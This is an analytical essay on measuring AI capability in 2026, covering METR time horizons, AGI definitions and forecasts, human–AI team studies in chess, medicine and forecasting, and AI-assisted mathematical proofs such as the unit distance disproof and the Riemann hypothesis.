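*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6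 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

These numbers are much less precise than the smooth curve on METR's chart suggests. Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR could only put its horizon between 5 and 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered an estimate for GPT-4 by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models hadn't changed. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Most human times in the November set are also estimates.

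A deeper difficulty with using human time as the measure is that nobody can time a person on a task that no person has ever finished. Those are the tasks that would best distinguish a superintelligence from a very good AGI. METR's scale also doesn't specify a point at which a system would count as either.

### Why the office gives shorter times

Most of METR's original tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the agents didn't have to deal with other agents, rarely had to manage limited resources, and made few mistakes that had serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert who already knew the project would need, because the people it hires know as little about a project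 as a new freelancer would.

Companies have begun to publish figures based on their own tasks and workers rather than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. So agents that complete about half of METR's week-long tasks may often fail at tasks that would take a person at OpenAI half a day.

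In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam estimates that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for some of OpenAI's tasks being ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, but Naam finds that the real-world figure is growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

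Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of an ordinary working task. His evidence for slow progress is less convincing, because it depends on choosing an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at a lower success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may also give harder work to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

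In its November update, METR also tried to measure judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

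### One model on every scale

Here is roughly where Fable 5.2 falls on each measure. Most of these placements are judgements based on related evidence, because the tests were run on other models.

| Measure | What would count as crossing the gap | Where Fable 5.2 stands |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | Competent or Expert for AGI, Superhuman for superintelligence | Around the border between Emerging and Competent overall, and much higher in mathematics |
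| Levels of Autonomy (Feng and colleagues) | No AGI threshold; the user's role shrinks to that of an observer | Any level, depending on how a developer sets it up |
| AGI score (Hendrycks and co-authors) | 100% | Probably above GPT-5's 57%, but short of 100% while it can't store what it learns |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better than people at most economically valuable work | Not close, especially if manual work counts |
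| Aguirre's three properties | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Close, if it runs as an agent |
| Time horizon (METR) | No threshold | About a working week or more, if it matches GPT-6 Astra |

The first row is the hardest to settle. Fable 5.2 can write a better legal summary or program than many skilled adults, which suggests a rating of Competent or above. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was among the models that missed Epoch AI's standard for employees. This evidence comes from only one research office, but the work there is largely reading, analysis and writing, which should suit a language model.

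The charter differs from the other measures on physical work. Anthropic has shown Fable 5.2 controlling robots that unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, including some tasks for which it had no specific training. This is progress, but it is still far from the work a janitor does in a morning.

### Uneven ability and the argument over the word

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, calling the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" is the usual word for AI that is very good at one task and poor at another that seems no harder to a person. AI can be jagged even within a single job. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35% at launching the training and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

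People and AI systems both have uneven abilities, but AI is harder to predict. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless at spreadsheets, but people know roughly what to expect from a surgeon. An employer who sees an AI prove a theorem can't safely conclude that it will notice a missing page in a contract. This unevenness also explains why experts can disagree about whether the same model is an AGI, since each may be thinking of different tasks.

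METR's time horizon leaves out the advantage that people gain from experience, because it compares people and agents when both are new to a task. Models with fixed weights don't learn on the job, whereas a new employee who starts at the same level as Fable 5.2 will probably be much better after six months. If developers found a good way for models to keep learning, AI could improve a lot at ordinary office work while its time horizon hardly changed.

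People who claim that AGI is already here usually point to the range of tasks a single model can do. It can now write software, translate and discuss medieval law, and it is hard to think of a person who can do as many things. Gubrud's original 1997 definition, quoted in the METR briefing, requires that AGI be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Present models are somewhere near that standard for desk work. The objections to the claim are mostly about weaknesses in reliability and learning, which the older definitions barely mention.

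Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument matters less than both sides suppose, because AGI isn't a useful milestone. If they are right about slow adoption, a business or government that knew a model had reached AGI would still know very little about what to do next. Their reasoning is persuasive against a single date for AGI, but less so against thresholds in general. A government that wants to restrict systems able to do advanced AI research needs to know when one exists, and the narrower measures are more helpful for that than a verdict on AGI.

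### What forecasters expect, and when

Forecasts of AGI also depend on which threshold the forecaster uses. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) mainly forecasts when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. All of its authors think this will probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its happening before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it was a year ago.

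The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a different milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the median answers of those who assumed this would happen this century, which were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events.

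Part of the difference comes from the word "every". If AI had an independent 99% chance of mastering each of 100 occupations by some date, it would have only a 37% chance of mastering them all. A single occupation that AI struggled to master could delay the panel's milestone for years. The panel also answered in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

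But the definitions can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat 90th-percentile professionals in nearly every desk job, and the AI Futures Project thinks this could easily happen by the end of 2027. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The AI Futures Project has made forecasts that were too early before. According to Naam, its original fast scenario had AI by now completing software tasks that take people months, while METR's latest horizon is about a week. The panel's forecast of 2047 may be too late, since it is hard to reconcile with horizons that double every few months unless the doubling slows down or judgement turns out to be far harder to automate than programming. METR's test-design task is direct evidence on how hard judgement is to automate, because replacing the best AI researchers would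 require models to think of experiments worth running. If the AI Futures Project is right, then well before the end of 2027 METR's staff should find AI-designed tests that they want to use.

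## Whether AI can outperform people who use AI

Most of these measures compare an AI with a person working without one. Outside a test, the person could use the AI too, so it may matter more whether the AI alone can beat a person who has its help. If people with AI always do at least as well as the AI alone, AI still extends what people can do, however capable it gets. If the person adds nothing or gets in the way, anyone who mainly wants a good result has a reason to leave people out.

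Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute disputes Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, he argues that for the claim to hold, AGI "would have to outperform humans using AGI", so people would have to become unnecessary even as its partners or supervisors. He expects people to stay useful because they and machines have different blind spots.

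People can in theory match an AI by following all its recommendations, but in practice they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Whether AI can outperform people who use it therefore depends on how real teams perform.

### How human partners became a weakness in chess

In "advanced chess", each side is a person working with a chess program. Gwern describes how the person's contribution shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters let programs do most of the playing, but won by choosing well among the moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other side made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. People now mostly prepare the program's openings.

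A person who improves a weak chess program's play can make a stronger program's play worse, even if her own skill stays the same. Suppose a program picks a bad move 10% of the time. Its human partner corrects half of the bad moves but also spoils 2% of the good ones. In a hundred moves, she fixes 5 and spoils 1.8, so the team plays better than the program alone. Now suppose a new program picks a bad move only 1% of the time. In a hundred moves, the same partner fixes an average of 0.5 and spoils about 2, so the team plays worse than the program alone. In general, if the AI errs with probability e, and the person corrects a fraction c of its errors and spoils a fraction w of its correct answers, she helps only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. In this example, she makes the play worse once the program's error rate falls below about 4%.

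This calculation doesn't depend on speed, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because speed matters so much in it. The same result could occur in any job where the AI's error rate fell far enough while the person's habits stayed the same.

Frey takes a more hopeful example from Go. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably defeat the best programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training. So a program far better than any person can still have a weakness that a person can exploit. However, the amateur was an opponent and could aim for those positions, while a person working with the program would have to recognise one when it came up and know what to play instead.

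### What experiments on teams have found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two average scores in standard deviations (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples.

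People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Results included | Team compared with the better of person or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and so could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine detail to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

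People aren't always good at judging when to trust an AI. In one set of experiments, people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%. With pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the team reached 90%. If the two partners made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird teams came fairly close to that limit, but the people judging reviews would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This counts against Frey's argument, because an AGI would by definition match or outdo skilled people at nearly every intellectual task.

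Most of the AI in those experiments was older software that only classified or predicted things. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing nearly all the searching and data extraction. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, an almost entirely new set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, teams again did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The results varied a great deal between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

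The experiments may understate how well people would do at work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant did about 30 tasks in a single session, had no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback. With feedback, teams did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so something else may explain the difference.

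Berger and colleagues also found three studies detailed enough to show how people learned. Participants who got useful signals learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. This is sensible, but a person who follows the AI can only match its performance.

Medicine provides a more realistic test, with trained professionals and a recent model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for real cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Each doctor did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. The plans were better when AI was available, but doctors with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. Doctors who used the model averaged fewer than two exchanges with it and often left out valuable recommendations it had given them.

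If the doctors had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI. So the doctors knew things that the AI missed, which supports Frey. But the calculation assumes that the doctors could have recognised the valuable advice, an ability that people in the hotel-review experiment lacked.

### Forecasting elections and oil prices

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of the future depends on chance, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anybody can know. If the true odds in an election are 70–30, no forecaster can do better than to say 70%.

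On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. This is a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with hundreds of entrants and questions such as the price of crude oil. AI systems also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas had built the winner in under 150 hours. An AFP story, The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, quotes a co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, who said that its own human superforecaster knows these systems will surpass him. (The company sells AI forecasts.)

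Human forecasters already use AI for research, so the Cup was partly a contest between AI alone and people with AI. But the standings don't show how much AI help each person had, and the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots from a separate qualifying round. The professionals have three days for each question and can read and discuss one another's forecasts, so they work as the kind of team that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. If an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave it. The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as if they had given 49% to outcomes that the professionals gave 60%. They averaged −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026)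 reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, as if the professionals had given 60% and the bots 59.8%.

A near-tie like this shows that the professionals no longer have a clear lead as a team, but as Metaculus warned after the spring contest, it doesn't show that the two teams are equally good. On this scale, a forecaster who always says 60% when the true chance is 70% scores only about 2 points a question less than one who says 70%. In the spring, with 99 questions, the plausible range ran from the professionals being 4.9 points better to the bots being 2.4 points better, so either team could have had a meaningful advantage. Individual professionals still do well. Four outscored every bot over the summer, down from nine in the spring.

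The contest also doesn't test whether the professionals could improve the bots' forecasts. Metaculus could find out by letting the professionals revise those forecasts and checking whether the revised versions are more accurate than the originals.

Another comparison is less informative than its headline. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. It pointed out that teams do better, and cited Metaculus professionals' large wins over bots. The objection to the old scores is fair, but the professionals' last large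 win was in 2025, and the 2026 contests used live teams.

Good Judgment also cited an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was given. An AI that mostly repeats market prices relies on the traders' judgement, and might do much worse if they stopped trading. Nobody has established how much the newest systems depend on these prices.

AI forecasters have less of a track record on questions that matter more for policy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the experts he consulted still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Forecasts over decades are untested because checking them takes decades. Alexander also points out that both people and AI have repeatedly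 underestimated AI's progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. People and AI shared this blind spot, whereas Frey's argument requires them to have different ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, though by a much smaller margin than it would have a year earlier. It will have failed if the bots move clearly ahead of the human forecasters, but if the two stay level for several more seasons, that would support the idea that both are near a limit set by chance.

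AI might replace human forecasters even if it only ever matches their accuracy, because customers will usually buy the cheaper of two equally accurate forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a rival AI company, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He thinks the remaining question is how much human supervision such systems need.

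### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They stressed self-interest because the subjects in many persuasion tests had nothing to lose. In one study they discuss, some participants talked to an AI and then only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Neither test shows that an AI could persuade someone to empty a savings account.

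A proper test would compare AI with trained human persuaders, some using AI and some not, on subjects with something real to lose. Researchers can't ethically let people lose their savings, so experiments will probably keep the stakes small. This makes the prediction hard to refute in a laboratory, and fraud records may be more useful.

The prediction could also be correct and still offer little protection. Suppose a skilled swindler succeeds with one person in a thousand and talks to 20 people a day. He finds a victim about every 50 days. An equally persuasive AI that held 100,000 conversations a day would find about 100 victims a day. A swindler who used the AI could do the same, so the AI would not have outperformed people who use AI, but many more people would lose their money.

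### Other AIs as partners

Frey is right that combining judgements helps when their blind spots differ, but the partner doesn't have to be a person. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest to predict how new business ventures would do. Adding the best human's predictions to those of the best model didn't improve on the model alone. Only pairing two AI models helped, and the gain was slight. The predictions were combined after they had been made separately, so people and models might do better if they worked together from the start. In the medical study, Wu and colleagues likewise found that general-purpose models did better in teams with other AIs.

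*Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) tested live teams in which one partner gave instructions for reproducing a target layout and an AI carried them out. Teams matched the target better when an AI gave the instructions than when a person did, mainly because people were worse at conveying the exact proportions of each element. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying what AI should do to become a larger part of human work, and this result is a small warning that AI may be better at it. The warning is small because the target was fixed in advance. When a customer wants a poster, the target is in her head, and an AI can't describe it without asking her.

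People would remain necessary to invention only if people with AGI did better than AGIs that check one another. Frey's best reasons for thinking they might do better concern the physical and social world. He compares invention to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because one rubber seal failed, although its engines and software worked. A new drug fails if nobody can test it, manufacture it or get it approved. Foreign delegations visited Henry Ford's factories because blueprints didn't contain the know-how they needed. Frey expects people to move to the remaining stages of discovery as AI automates the early ones.

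Those stages would give people something to do. But if a person is the slowest part of a process, a company also has the most to gain from replacing her, and Gwern argues that she may already be doing more harm than good. He gives the example of airline pilots, since human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents and it isn't clear that having a pilot makes a flight safer. But accident reports record the crashes that pilots cause, not the ones they prevent. We have to count both to know whether a human partner is worth having, as in the chess calculation.

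Participants in these experiments did not decide what counted as success, because their task, such as identifying fake reviews or matching a layout, was already set. People might therefore keep deciding what counts as success after they stop improving the answers, and might also keep the right to overrule an AI for the sake of accountability. In the chess example, the better program's partner raises its bad moves from 1 in 100 to about 2.5 in 100. A chess club might accept that because its members enjoy playing, but a hospital with the same figures would have to justify the extra mistakes to its patients.

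## Whether AI systems already create new knowledge

The teams in those experiments worked on tasks that somebody could score. A creator has to produce something that nobody knew, without a person supplying the decisive idea. The best evidence on whether AI has done this comes from mathematics, because a computer can check a proof and mathematicians know fairly well which methods already existed.

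Five results from 2026 stand out. Several of them rely on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who had the decisive idea | Who checked it | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | OpenAI staff, from a set of Erdős's problems | The model | Nine outside mathematicians | A use of number theory that disproved the conjecture |
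| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | OpenAI staff | Two mathematicians in Madrid for the strategy, AI agents for the missing step | Lean | A force smooth enough to meet the official conditions |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge | People and AI together | Lean | The fluid breaks down by itself |
| Matrix multiplication (October and November) | Researchers posed it decades ago | The AI | Outside researchers and Lean | The exact exponent, 9/4 |
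| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge | Alpöge for the direction, Claude for much of the rest | Lean | A proof, after 167 years |

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ steps. Over decades, researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to fall to 2. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). If n is 10,000 and we ignore constant factors, the exponents 3, 2.37 and 2.25 give about a trillion, 3 billion and 1 billion steps. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it independently. OpenAI's November paper adds that no method can have a lower exponent. An AI that only repeated what experts had written would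 have been more likely to say that the exponent is 2.

### How the unit distance idea works

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance. In a large grid, most points have 12 others exactly 5 units away, reached by going 5 steps along a row or column, or 3 steps one way and 4 the other. If we shrink the grid until those 5 units become 1, it has about 6n pairs of points one unit apart. Some longer distances connect each point to more others but need a larger grid, so the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

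In *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) reported that a general-purpose model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Any such δ, however small, is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems that also contain irrational numbers such as the square root of 5. The numbers in such a system would crowd together without limit if drawn on a plane, but they form a regular lattice in a space with more dimensions. The model took the lattice points in a limited region of that space and projected them onto the plane. Some numbers in the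 system have size exactly 1 in every coordinate, so adding any of them to a point moves it one unit on the plane. Each of these numbers therefore produces pairs one unit apart throughout the projected points.

Larger systems have more dimensions, and each added dimension multiplies both the number of points and the number of pairs. Suppose, with invented figures, that it multiplies the points by 1,000 and the pairs by 1,100. The number of pairs will then be the number of points raised to the power of about 1.014, however many dimensions there are. In Erdős's grid, the corresponding power falls towards 1 as the grid grows.

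A mathematician generalising the grid would naturally choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, Sawin explains that this only recovers Erdős's result, whichever system one chooses. The approach therefore gives no reason to think that changing the system could help. The model instead limited the region from which it took points and kept enlarging the system. This works only if there are infinitely many larger systems whose lattices don't become too sparse, and number theorists had already proved that there are.

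### Old tools and a new use

The nine mathematicians were impressed to different degrees. Arul Shankar wrote that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, made a more modest claim in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model hadn't invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". These judgements are compatible, because the model used existing tools on a problem where they hadn't been tried. In Boden's terms, it combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.

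Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says that to find the same construction, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory. Jacob Tsimerman came close. He had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size and thought of letting them grow, but he found that intimidating and knew that it often doesn't work.

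Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that experts like the nine would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent studying the AI's. But without the AI's proof, she adds, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Her argument makes the mathematics look easier and the model's judgement look more important. This is a strong case of AI as a creator because, although OpenAI's staff chose the problem, the model decided to spend most of its effort on a counterexample and recognised a promising route when it reached one.

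Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try a sequence of growing number systems. He thinks the set would be fairly short. If each hint amounts to a yes-or-no choice, 10,000 agents could try every combination of 13 hints at once, but each additional hint would double the number of agents needed. An AI that finds proofs needing many more hints therefore can't rely on brute force alone and must be good at guessing which hints to try. In May, Gowers expected that AI would soon solve problems that people couldn't dismiss afterwards as easier than they had seemed.

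A second system has since reached much the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes software that organises many AI agents, which in this case ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The system worked over 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts forward, and produced a 22-page draft with the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The success in May was therefore probably not a fluke of one model. However, the researchers already knew that the problem was worth the computing time, which nobody had known before that success.

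### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes question is whether the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid, as the equations describe it, can grow without limit in a finite time, or "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the winning strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Most specialists relied on computer simulations, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa built blowups analytically from an infinite sequence of layers.

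Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained on the social network Mastodon that each new layer is a small correction that varies rapidly from place to place. The slower flow around it amplifies the correction, which takes over at the right time for the next layer to begin. Each layer needed only a smooth outside force to push the fluid, but the combined force was too rough to meet the official conditions.

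AI helped two teams get past this obstacle. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge first produced a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's agents then produced one for the Navier–Stokes equations.

OpenAI's staff managed the search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and AI agents supplied the mathematics. By the company's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff gave the four official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, two aiming at a proof and two at a disproof. A group of nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, the Euler equations without any force, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best insights from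 each group and pass them to the others.

Buckmaster suspects the agents may have had other help. He had put drafts of his work with Alpöge into Codex, and OpenAI started its project on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved Millennium Problems. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster calls OpenAI's use of a force "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else trying that route. He also says OpenAI wanted Alpöge, who works for its rival Anthropic, left out as an author. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

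OpenAI has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026). The pair obtained their Euler result on 15 August, so if OpenAI is right, the model can't have learned the finished argument from their prompts. The use of a force is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two official versions that ask for a disproof allow one, and OpenAI assigned both. Bubeck told Scientific American that OpenAI's Euler solution used totally different means from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster says he isn't accusing anyone and has asked for an independent investigation.

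The rumour, a hint in Gowers's terms, helped OpenAI even if no data leaked, because news that a famous problem may have been solved is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it. Tao warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to prompt such an effort.

The dispute tends to obscure the credit due to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society (2026) described the solution as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, following a strategy close to theirs and Fan Zheng's. The agents still supplied a step that the strategy's inventors had been unable to take. But this is a weaker case of AI as a creator than the unit distance problem, for which nobody had laid out a strategy.

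On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge showed the stronger result that Navier–Stokes can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also wrote a readable proof for the Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) credits the mathematicians, working "with heavy AI assistance". Tao doesn't specify there which ideas came from people and which from machines, and in such a close collaboration the participants themselves might not be able to tell.

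### The Riemann hypothesis and proofs nobody understands

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function, the points where its value is zero, which control how the prime numbers are spread out. A member of Anthropic's staff had asked Claude to attempt it earlier in the year. Anthropic reported that Claude failed but made unexpected progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. On 6 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Alpöge's timeline runs from that announcement to the full proof about six weeks later.

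In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had been combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example involves Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a simpler relative of the hypothesis. The method depends on functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, which have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Claude proposed linking together objects called theta lifts, each of which would imitate one repetition, and suggested that a calculation about the primes up to X needs a chain of √X links, or a thousand links for primes up to a million.

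By this account, Alpöge had the idea that started the search, and Claude had several of the ideas that finished it. Nobody has shown that Claude would have found the starting point alone. Its earlier failure is some evidence that it wouldn't have, although that attempt came before OpenAI's October result. Still, Alpöge had to ask Claude to explain parts of their joint proof, so he could hardly have supplied all of its decisive ideas.

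The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told reporters he was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize, whose rules predate AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand.

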